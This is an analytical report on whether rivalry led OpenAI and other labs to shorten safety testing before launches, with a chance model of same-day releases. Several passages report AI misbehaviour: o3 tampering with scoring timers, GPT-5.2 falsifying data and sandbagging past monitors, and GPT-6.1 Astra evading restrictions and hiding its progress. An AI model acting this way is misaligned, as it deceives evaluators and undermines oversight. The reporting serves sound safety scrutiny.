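OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, on Monday 13 May 2024. Google's annual developer conference, I/O, opened the next morning. Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’*, wrote that OpenAI might have drawn some attention away from Google. Google announces the conference date weeks ahead, so OpenAI only had to guess that Google would show something worth upstaging.

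The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's executives had wanted to show GPT-4o before Google's conference. The launch date alone would be weak evidence that Google influenced the timing, because no other planned date has become public.

The effect on testing is better documented. In July 2024 The Washington Post interviewed three people familiar with the launch, in a story the Sun Journal carried in full. They said safety staff felt pressed to hurry through the new tests because OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date. The company sent invitations to a launch party before testing had begun. Testers then completed the evaluations in a single week, despite employees' complaints, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

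OpenAI disputed the conclusion but few of the facts. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". An unnamed member of the preparedness team, put forward by OpenAI, confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He thought this was enough time to complete them but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. Because the company and its critics agree that testing took one week, this is the most reliable figure on testing time for any of the three launches.

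The same man said the team had held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that the group would have little time to read them. In April he had agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

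The fallback was a sensible precaution because it spared OpenAI a choice between a dangerous launch and a cancelled one. But it also let OpenAI keep its launch date, the day before Google's, whatever the testers found. The results would affect only which version OpenAI showed.

Outsiders saw no test results for GPT-4o until OpenAI released the full *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which is dated 8 August, 87 days after the launch. OpenAI had published GPT-4's system card on launch day. GPT-4o's overall risk rating was medium. According to a Verge report excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*, the model was rated low risk in every area except persuasion, where some of its writing samples swayed readers more than human-written text did, although the samples were not more persuasive overall.

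Persuasion is also the only area where a source has claimed that the hurried tests missed something. The Wall Street Journal's sources said an analysis after the launch put GPT-4o above OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. The published rating was within the limit, and OpenAI has not released anything that explains the difference.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in parts and held back the part that still needed work, as Held said it had. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to expose its faults, tested it from early March to late June 2024, finishing about six weeks after the launch. The late testing was less of a problem than it looks, because much of the red teamers' work concerned live speech, and OpenAI did not begin releasing the new voice mode to the public until late July. One fault they looked for was the model imitating the user's own voice, which happened rarely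 in testing.

The preparedness representative recalled the team concluding, "Let's not do it again", and Held promised more time in future. By October, however, Fortune (2024) was reporting staff complaints that OpenAI had released its next major model, o1, too early.

### o3: days instead of months

No single rival event prompted the release of o3 in April 2025. OpenAI had previewed the model in December 2024, but in February 2025 Altman said the company would build it into GPT-5 rather than release it separately. On 4 April he reversed this and promised o3 within a couple of weeks. Since February, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went to the top of several rankings, and Meta was about to release Llama 4. Altman mentioned neither model. He said that GPT-5 was proving harder to put together than expected and that the extra time would make it much better. OpenAI released o3 on 16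 April.

Five days before the launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary from Investing.com, cites eight unnamed sources, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a summary by The Decoder, contrasts this with the six months of testing for GPT-4 and attributes the cuts to OpenAI's effort to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. According to Windows Central, a former tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

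The Financial Times's sources also complained that OpenAI often tested checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and then released a later version. Their other complaint concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on specialized material. A model fine-tuned on virology papers, for example, might help with a weapon in ways the ordinary version can't. OpenAI had said it would test fine-tuned versions, but critics could find few such results for its newest models.

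OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly through automated tests. It said the checkpoints were essentially the same as the models it released. It also argued that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that its own methods were the best it could manage.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) supports part of this answer. The company ran easily repeated tests throughout training and on several intermediate versions, then ran final automated tests on the launch candidates. It also tested versions of o3 trained not to refuse dangerous requests, which is one kind of special training, though not the kind the critics had most in mind. The card came out with the models and was the first under a revised Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published a day earlier with a new clause about rivals.

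According to the card, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, spent 15 days testing o3 and its smaller sibling, o4-mini. That was short, but other testers could have had less time, and METR itself sometimes had. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, METR received an earlier version of the model one week before the launch. METR's time therefore roughly doubled between the two launches, which complicates the story that testing was collapsing to "days" in those months.

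METR was still not satisfied with the o3 evaluation, which it said was done "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the model. METR had caught o3 cheating in about 1% of attempts. In one task, which was to make a piece of code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer.

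As METR's remark about effort implies, the main danger of a hurried test is that it makes a model look safer than it is. Testers who run out of time will usually underestimate a model's abilities, because they have not yet found the instructions or tools that bring them out. This hardly matters for a model far below a capability threshold, but OpenAI judged that o3 was close to one. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. By August, it was applying the safeguards for the higher level to GPT-5.

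### GPT-5.2: from Gemini 3 to the launch

By late 2025 Google had recovered from its botched launch of Bard. It released Gemini 3 on 18 November, six days after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and added it to its search engine the same day. Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

In late November, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025), Altman warned staff in a memo of "temporary economic headwinds" and "rough vibes". On Monday 1 December he sent another memo, declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The Information obtained it first, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed it through unnamed sources of its own. In the memo, Altman promised a new model the following week and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal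 tests.

Later that week, Tom Warren of The Verge reported (in an article copied by the site techyes) that OpenAI had originally planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December, but pressure from competitors had led it to aim for the 9th. According to 9to5Mac, his sources described the model as OpenAI's first response to Gemini 3. Warren cautioned that OpenAI often changes its launch dates because of technical problems, server shortages, or rivals' announcements and leaks. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. If Warren was right about the original plan, competition brought the launch forward by less than three weeks.

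OpenAI executives overruled staff who had asked for a later release so they could improve the model, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The article doesn't mention safety, and the staff may simply have wanted to make the model faster or more accurate.

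Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, denied that the memo had set the date. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the company had been building the model for many months. Executives said selected customers had been trying it for several weeks, so they must have had a version before 1 December.

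Her denial is probably true about the memo. Altman's promise of a model "next week" shows that the launch was already close when he declared the emergency. The product also supports her denial. He had asked for a faster, more reliable and more personal ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presents a model for professional work and long-running tasks. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* (2025), Mowshowitz found that people strongly disliked its personality, and he did not expect it to solve the problems behind the code red. OpenAI planned a second model for January, with better images and a better personality, which fits the memo much more closely.

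But Google's launch of Gemini 3 could have led OpenAI to move the date in the last week of November, before Altman sent his memo to the staff. In the version on LexisNexis, Simo went further and denied that the alarm over Google had sped up new models at all, which contradicts Warren's sources. Nobody has published the internal schedule that would settle the question, and Simo had an obvious reason not to present her company's best model as a hurried reply to a competitor.

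### What OpenAI postponed, and what it tested

The code red was to last eight weeks. AP reported that OpenAI postponed work on advertising, on agents for shopping and health, and on Pulse, which prepares a personal morning briefing. Schechner and colleagues also reported a pause for the video generator Sora. None of the reports mentions a safety project among the delays. During these weeks, OpenAI also delayed one risky feature for a stated safety reason. Altman had promised an "adult mode" for December that would allow erotic conversations, but Simo now expected it early in 2026 because OpenAI wanted to get better at detecting users' ages first.

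The memo's instructions for improving ChatGPT were more worrying than its list of delays. Altman called for "better use of user signals", such as people's choices between two answers, and gave topping LM Arena as an example of the goal. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on such signals, which made it very popular, but in spring 2025 the model also became so flattering that some users' families blamed it for delusions and suicides. According to Schechner and colleagues, some staff had warned earlier that overusing the signals could make a model unsafe. Altman believed the company had since dealt with the worst of the problem, and a spokeswoman said it balanced user feedback with expert review.

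Rivals can affect safety this way even when the release date doesn't change. A developer that wants to regain first place in a popularity ranking has a reason to train its model to please users, and it could spend months testing for bioweapons risks without noticing the harm this does. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI gave the signals more weight after December.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, came out on launch day. OpenAI did not state how long the testing took, and no reporter has supplied a figure, so the claim that it rushed the safety tests for this model has no direct evidence behind it. The card does contain a few loose ends:

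- GPT-5.2 Instant, the quicker version, resisted some jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) less well than its predecessor. OpenAI put part of this down to faulty grading and left the rest for future updates.
- In one hacking test the company ran 34 of 40 tasks because of trouble moving the others to its own systems.
- Two outside groups, Irregular and Apollo Research, reported results. METR did not.

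None of these is alarming. The missing tasks would matter more if the model had been near OpenAI's threshold for hacking, but it did worse on the hacking test than a model OpenAI had already released. Apollo found that GPT-5.2 sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task, at rates similar to other recent models, and thought it probably couldn't cause a catastrophe by scheming.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it to spot bad behaviour. On 24 April 2026, OpenAI added the finding that this was somewhat harder with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5. In one group of tests, where a model may deliberately do badly, OpenAI found what seemed to be real cases that a monitor could not catch. It might have learned this before the launch, but only by waiting much longer. OpenAI's researchers published the set of tests in December 2025,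 the month GPT-5.2 came out, and the company added the same kind of results to o3's card a year after o3 launched. The finding seems to have come late because the tests were new rather than because OpenAI skipped them.

The earlier launch probably helped users in one respect. GPT-5.1 had scored worse than its predecessor on conversations about mental health and emotional dependence, and GPT-5.2 fixed this. Delaying GPT-5.2 until the end of December would have left hundreds of millions of people with the weaker model over the holidays. Simo told reporters that the new model improved "pretty much every dimension of safety", which is nearly right, though the jailbreak result is the clearest exception.

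### A shorter calendar or weaker testing?

Reported testing times often measure different things. One figure may cover all the safety work on a model and another only the last round of tests on the finished version.

| Model and testers | Time | What they worked on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all safety work | About 6 months | Successive versions, with attacks on the launch version 4 days before release |
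| GPT-4o, OpenAI's preparedness team | 1 week | The finished model, after dry runs |
| GPT-4o, outside red teamers | About 10 weeks before launch and 6 after | Successive versions, largely for speech |
| GPT-4.5, METR | 1 week | An earlier version |
| o3, METR | 15 days | Earlier versions |
| o3, some other testers | Days | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2, selected customers | "Several weeks" | Usefulness, not safety |

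The well-known contrast between six months for GPT-4 and days for o3 compares the first row with the sixth. But GPT-4's six months covered far more than tests of the finished version. GPT-4o's single week was no shorter when measured from the finished model to the launch. If the Financial Times's sources are right, people did get less time to explore a model without knowing what they were looking for.

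Automation, which OpenAI has pointed to, can fit more testing into less time. A computer can put several hundred virology questions to a model overnight and repeat this for every new version, so a week of such testing in 2025 could cover more than a month did in 2022. More staff and better access can also make up for lost days. OpenAI has described giving outside testers early versions, models with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's private reasoning, all of which save them work.

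But an automated test can find only the dangers that someone has already thought to test for. No one had thought to test for the abilities that testers discovered two months into their work on GPT-4, or for o3's trick with the timer, which METR had to recognise as cheating before it could count instances of it. The time testers spend looking for such surprises is hard to replace. Automation is therefore a good response to the criticism that OpenAI ran fewer tests, but it does little to address the concern that OpenAI might miss something new.

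Testing should also take longer when a model differs more from the last one. GPT-5.2 was the second update to GPT-5 in four months, and OpenAI kept largely the same safeguards. GPT-4o could listen and speak in a new way, and o3 was better at working on its own than METR had projected. If a company has only a few weeks to test each model, the lack of time is a more serious problem for models like GPT-4o and o3.

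Fear of rivals very likely led OpenAI to release GPT-4o sooner, and probably GPT-5.2 as well. GPT-4o is the only one of the three models for which OpenAI's own staff admitted that the schedule had compressed safety testing. For o3, eight sources and METR's complaint make a fairly strong case that testers had too little time, but the link to any particular rival is weak. Nobody has shown that a shortened test missed a serious danger that a longer one would have caught. That is some reassurance, but outsiders would also struggle to find a danger that the testers missed.

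### Did ChatGPT's users leave for Google?

Altman regards a new competitor as something like a pandemic, to be fought before it spreads, a person briefed on OpenAI's thinking told Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*. A company with that attitude will act before it has proof that its customers are leaving. In December 2025 the evidence was mixed:

- Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. ChatGPT had more than 800 million a week, which is a stricter measure.
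- Visits to Gemini's website rose by 14.3% in November, to 1.35 billion. ChatGPT's fell slightly, to 5.84 billion, its second monthly decline of the year.
- Among business customers, Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share at 27%, Google's at 21% and Anthropic's at 40%. OpenAI disputed the figures and pointed out that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

Google was gaining quickly but from far behind, and one slow month for ChatGPT did not mean that users were leaving en masse. An OpenAI employee told Kahn and colleagues that staff were not worried about developers leaving for Google in large numbers. Both products kept growing. In February 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than 750 million monthly users for Gemini, and OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT.

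OpenAI's fear of a mass departure to Google did not come true, at least in that period, but it was not necessarily foolish, because the company's response may have helped to prevent it. According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, GPT-5.2 drew level with Gemini 3 Pro on an independent index of coding ability. Without that release, more people might have switched. Forecasts of this kind can be self-defeating, just as the 2022 rumour about Anthropic's chatbot may have been partly self-fulfilling. However, OpenAI would surely have lost only a small part of the users it feared losing if it had delayed the release by two or three weeks.

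OpenAI may also have focused on the wrong rival. It lost business customers mostly to Anthropic, and in 2026 Simo told employees that Anthropic's progress should be a wake-up call, according to Calcalist, citing The Wall Street Journal.

### Google, xAI, Anthropic and the launches of 2026

Most of the public evidence on this subject is about OpenAI, partly because so many of its current and former employees have talked to reporters. Much less is known about how long its competitors test their models, which isn't evidence that they test for longer. Public information about them mostly concerns late or missing documents.

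Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for launching Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, which xAI published in late August. Both delays were shorter than the 87 days OpenAI took to publish its system card for GPT-4o. As with GPT-4o, the companies may have finished their tests on time and only reported them late, but customers and critics could not check this until weeks after the launch. There is no good evidence that a rival's schedule caused either delay.

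Anthropic was more direct in February 2026, when it wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff under time pressure had used the model to fix the software for its own evaluations and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its makers did not intend, could influence the tests meant to catch it. OpenAI's answer in 2025 did not mention this risk of automation. Anthropic did not say where the time pressure came from, but because the company published this account itself, it is better evidence of hurry than most of what reporters have learned about OpenAI.

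The public evidence on testing time is much poorer for OpenAI's 2026 launches than for GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.2. In August, after a safety scare involving OpenAI's AI agents, Altman told TIME that "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. Outsiders could test that statement if each system card said when OpenAI's safety testers received the final model and when the company set the launch date.

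## Same-day launches: coincidence or design?

On Thursday 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, within about half an hour of each other. The French AI school aivancity called the timing "too perfect to be a coincidence". If that is right, at least one company knew its rival's plans almost to the minute and acted on them. But two companies that launch often will sometimes share a day by accident, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often.

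### The morning of 5 February

Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.6 was public by 10:14 a.m. in San Francisco, the timestamp on Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases New Model That’s Adept at Financial Research* (2026). Oxford e-Research Centre's *MondAI Roundup* (2026) puts that launch and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex "within minutes of each other". Anthropic was comparing Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from December, when OpenAI launched the new model, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), so the comparison was out of date almost at once.

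OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* and Deep News' *AI Programming Battle Ignites as OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Launch New Models* both state that OpenAI timed its announcement to match Anthropic's. They share so many phrases, including "opening salvo", that they probably derive from the same article and should count as one source. Neither cites a person or document for the claim, and OODA Loop gives the wrong day of the week for the launch.

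According to another story, both companies planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, until Anthropic moved its launch fifteen minutes earlier to be first. Bloomberg's timestamp fits a launch at 9:45 just as well as one at 10:00. Without an on-the-record statement or a document to support it, the story is a rumour.

Both companies also had the same reason to launch that week: they had bought advertisements for the Super Bowl on Sunday 8 February. OpenAI's was for Codex, its coding product, and cost $10–20 million by the Oxford e-Research Centre's estimate. Spending that much to advertise Codex gave OpenAI an obvious reason to release a better Codex model a few days earlier. Each company could therefore have picked that Thursday without knowing the other's date.

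### Other shared days

The most crowded launch day was 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic opened Claude to customers, and Google announced an interface that would let software developers use its PaLM language model. Five days earlier, the German news site Heise had quoted Andreas Braun, a Microsoft Germany executive, as saying that GPT-4 would arrive the following week. With that warning, Google and Anthropic could have timed the launch of products they had already finished, but nobody has shown that either did.

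On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5, and a few hours later OpenAI showed the first videos from Sora, its video generator. Both companies offered only previews, Google to a limited group of developers and OpenAI to testers and some artists. The public could not use Sora until that December, so if OpenAI picked the date to take attention from Google, it did not cut testing short to do so.

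A coincidence that gets less attention came on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and run.

The two companies launched models on the same day again on 22 September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 within hours of OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Nolan reported in *What AI slowdown?* (2026). All three were cheaper models released during a price war. A price war gives each company a reason to respond quickly to the other, but it also leads both to prepare similar products at about the same time.

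People often mention near misses alongside same-day launches. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic's latest model. The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released major models in the same week in early September.

### What chance predicts

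Suppose one lab makes *a* launches a year and another makes *b*, each on a day drawn at random from *D* possible days. Whenever the first lab launches, the chance that the second launches on the same day is *b/D*. Over a year the expected number of shared days is therefore

*ab/D*.

If two companies each launch eight times a year, on dates chosen independently and at random from 250 working days, they would share an average of 0.26 launch days a year (64/250), or about one every four years. But companies tend to avoid Fridays and holiday weeks. If only 150 days a year are attractive, the average rises to 0.43, or about one every two years and four months.

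Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, compiled a calendar of model releases to study how share prices react to them. It lists 29 launches by five leading developers from 18 April 2024 to 5 March 2026: nine by OpenAI, seven by Anthropic, five by Google and four each by Meta and DeepSeek. That period had about 470 working days, or 282 favoured days at 150 a year.

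The calendar stops in March 2026. For the rest of that year, Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 4.8* lists four Opus models after Opus 4.6. Counting those five, Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic made at least seven launches between January and 22 September, and OpenAI made at least six.

| Developers and period | Launches | Expected shared days, all working days | Expected shared days, favoured days only |
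|---|---|---|---|
| Two imaginary labs, one year | 8 and 8 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, April 2024 to March 2026 | 9 and 7 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| All five developers, April 2024 to March 2026 | 29 in total | 0.70 | 1.16 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, January to 22 September 2026 | 6 and 7 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The expected number of shared launch days is about five times higher for all five developers than for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, because five companies make ten pairs. The calendar leaves out GPT-5.3-Codex and so has no shared day. With that model added, it has one, compared with an expected 0.74 over all working days or 1.23 over favoured days. A single shared day among the five developers in almost two years is therefore about what chance predicts.

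The result is a little more surprising for someone who had named OpenAI and Anthropic in advance. The chance that those two would share at least one launch day in the period was about 14%, or 22% on favoured days. But people usually notice a striking pair first and calculate the odds later, if at all, and they pay little attention to days when only one company launched something.

The shared launch days in 2026 are harder to attribute to chance, but they can't settle whether anyone planned the dates, because the probability depends heavily on what counts as a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic shared two days in under nine months. The probability of two or more shared days by chance is about 2%, or 6% allowing for favoured days. If each company made ten launches in those months, which is plausible once smaller models count, the probability rises to 11%, or 23% allowing for favoured days.

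The published calendar has the same weakness. It omits both models released on 5 August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*). Including minor models adds shared days, but it also makes coincidental ones more likely. If both labs double their number of launches, the number of shared days expected by chance quadruples.

Launches also bunch together, while the formula treats them as evenly spread. The calendar lists five launches by four developers between 12 November and 11 December 2025, but none in the eleven weeks between Claude 4 in May and GPT-5 in August. Bunching makes same-day launches more common even if no developer is watching its rivals. Industry conferences have a similar effect, though a rival can also time a launch to upstage the host, as OpenAI reportedly intended with GPT-4o.

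The formula is more informative about launches a few days apart. If two labs each have eight launches a year, almost three pairs of launches a year should fall within five working days of each other by chance (64 × 11/250, counting the day itself and five days on either side). The one-week gap between Anthropic's model and GPT-5.5 therefore needs no special explanation.

If three companies each make four launches a year, all three should launch on the same working day by chance about once in a thousand years, or once in 350 years if they favour the same days. Even with a generous allowance for selective memory, the three launches on 14 March 2023 are hard to explain as pure chance. Possible causes include the advance notice of GPT-4 and the general rush to release chatbots that spring.

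Same-day launches should become more common as the number of models grows, even if developers don't plan them. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* ranks the model among the 155 that the research group was tracking at the model's release, and among 240 later in 2026.

### How a company can match a rival within minutes

A company can match a rival's launch day without rushing its engineers, because by the week of a launch it has usually finished the model, loaded it onto servers and written the announcement. Outsiders may already be using the model. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* describes how customers including Shopify, Lovable and bolt.new tested Opus 4.6 early. The company then only has to publish some web pages and switch on access, which it can do minutes after a competitor's announcement or delay until the following week.

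A company also has to find out when its competitor will move, which it can do in many ways. Companies often brief journalists before a launch under an embargo, an agreement not to publish until a set time. These journalists know the launch time, and many cover both companies. Business partners and customers also know roughly when to expect a model. Reuters reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the advisers on their stock market listings for insight into each other's plans. Some banks that worked for both put up internal barriers to stop leaks.

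Information about a rival's next release is sometimes public. Traces of new OpenAI and Anthropic models appeared online on the weekend before 2 November 2026, according to 新智元's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), a Chinese technology report. One user's billing record showed that the unannounced GPT-6.2 Astra had handled 19.8% of that account's requests. Others found the name Claude Mythos 5.5 in Anthropic's published code, and the model also appeared in Microsoft's cloud catalogue. Neither leak included a launch hour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month, but Anthropic's next release was called Mythos 5.2, so either the leaked name was wrong or it belongs to a later model.

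Even launches minutes apart can be a coincidence. If two companies each launch at a random time in the same four-hour morning, there is a 23% chance that they launch within half an hour of each other. The chance is higher if both prefer the same hour, as two San Francisco companies might well do if they want coverage in New York before the end of the working day.

Chance, the Super Bowl and deliberate matching all remain possible explanations for the 5 February launches. The small gap between them makes matching somewhat more likely than if they had come at opposite ends of the day, but an internal message setting the time would be far better evidence.

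### Hours and weeks of testing

Even if a company deliberately matched a rival's launch date, that would reveal little about safety, because outsiders can't tell from the date whether testing was cut short. Suppose a company plans to launch on 10 February but moves the launch to the 5th to match a rival. It would lose no testing if its tests finished on the 3rd, but three days of testing if they were due to run until the 8th.

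Moving a launch by a week or more can matter, but moving it by a few hours can hardly matter unless testers are still working that morning. OpenAI was still testing GPT-4's launch version four days before the release, so launching a week earlier would have meant cancelling those tests or running them on an earlier version. The reported change of up to three weeks in GPT-5.2's launch date was also large enough to matter.

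The best evidence of hurry on 5 February remains Anthropic's admission of time pressure in its system card for Opus 4.6. That pressure came before the launch and would have been just as serious if OpenAI had released nothing that day. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex raised unprecedented cybersecurity risks, which made careful testing especially important. The time of the announcement doesn't show how long OpenAI spent on those risks.

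The two launches on 22 September came soon after both companies had called for a slowdown, which made the timing look worse. Nolan reported that, according to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing to date and outside groups had evaluated the model. It also launched with the same tier of safeguards as Fable 5.1, a more advanced model. This is the company's own account, but it concerns the testing itself, so it is more relevant than the few hours between the launches.

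Matching a rival's launch date carries some smaller risks. Once reporters know the launch time, a company that finds a problem the night before has to cancel publicly, so it may be tempted to decide that the problem is minor. Outside reviewers also have two sets of safety documents to read at once.

OpenAI resisted that temptation a week later. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and its developer conference on 29 September was an ideal occasion to promote the model, but it postponed the release just before the conference. 梁 (2026), in *你放假，AI在进化*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had missed the company's thresholds for staying within its authorised limits and for telling users clearly what it had done. In some tests, when its normal route to a goal was blocked, the model tried to get around the restriction or hid its progress.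 OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, instead, and by early November it was trying out GPT-6.2 Astra.

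## DeepSeek R1 and the estimate of how far behind Chinese developers are

American developers also have to guess how fast their Chinese competitors are moving. Before 2025 they seldom gave a public figure for how far behind those competitors were. Altman wrote in The Washington Post in July 2024 that the United States had a lead in AI but that keeping it was far from guaranteed. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had estimated that May that the country was two or three years ahead. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had a more exact forecast, it has not become public, so outsiders have few forecasts to check against what happened.

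Later measurements suggest that Schmidt was too confident. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, roughly matched Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had launched 9.8 months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks such gaps, lists no wider one.

Less than four weeks later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach with a preview of o1 the previous September. R1 performed on par with o1, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025), at a thirtieth of o1's cost, by an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. R1 was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it.

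R1 was a surprise mainly because DeepSeek had mastered a new technique so quickly. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, credits the company with shifting to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. This is a narrower achievement than catching up with them in every area.

Investors were more pessimistic, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on Monday 27 January. Amodei responded that week in an essay. He wrote that V3 performed close to the level of US models seven to ten months older, which is consistent with the later measurement, and that R1 was less interesting than V3.

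### "We will pull up some releases"

Altman replied to R1 that Monday night. He called it impressive for the price, promised "much better models" and added "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later. Anyone who saw only those two events would conclude that DeepSeek had hurried OpenAI, but the earlier dates point the other way:

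- **20 December 2024:** Altman previewed o3 and o3-mini and said that o3-mini would launch around the end of January, Quartz reported. He also invited outside safety researchers to sign up to test the models.
- **17 January 2025:** He thanked those researchers and said OpenAI had finalized a version and planned to ship it in "~a couple of weeks", in a post that Windows Central reproduced.
- **20 January:** DeepSeek released R1.
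- **27 January:** Altman promised to bring releases forward.
- **31 January:** OpenAI (2025) launched o3-mini.

OpenAI launched o3-mini exactly two weeks after the post of 17 January, so R1 did not bring the launch forward. R1 is also very unlikely to have shortened the outside testing, which seems to have finished before R1 appeared. At most, DeepSeek gave OpenAI a reason not to delay the launch.

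The technology site BGR guessed that Altman meant o3. In December he had promised to release that model shortly after o3-mini, but OpenAI didn't release it until April. Of the two models with a known earlier schedule, one arrived on time and the other late. Altman may have been thinking of products whose planned dates never became public, but no known early release matches his remark.

R1 probably influenced how OpenAI offered o3-mini. On 23 January Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini too. DeepSeek was already giving away a comparable model, though Altman did not say this was the reason.

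R1 may also have changed OpenAI's position on open models. At the end of January, Altman conceded that the company was on the wrong side of history and needed a new strategy (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). OpenAI released its gpt-oss models six months later. Opinions differ on how much DeepSeek influenced this. That spring, Fortune (2025) quoted an industry figure who did not see an open OpenAI model as a big reaction to DeepSeek.

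### Measuring the lag

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's current level. An estimate of that lead is a forecast, which can be checked against when the rival reaches that level.

The best-known recent estimate is retrospective instead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the best open-weight model on an index of general ability and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months.

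Such a figure grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the company had unveiled the model on 23 October, and the gap was 52 days counting from then. The 52-day figure is more useful to a US developer wondering what Moonshot can do, because the company plainly had the model by 23 October, but the date of the weights matters more to someone worried about what criminals can download.

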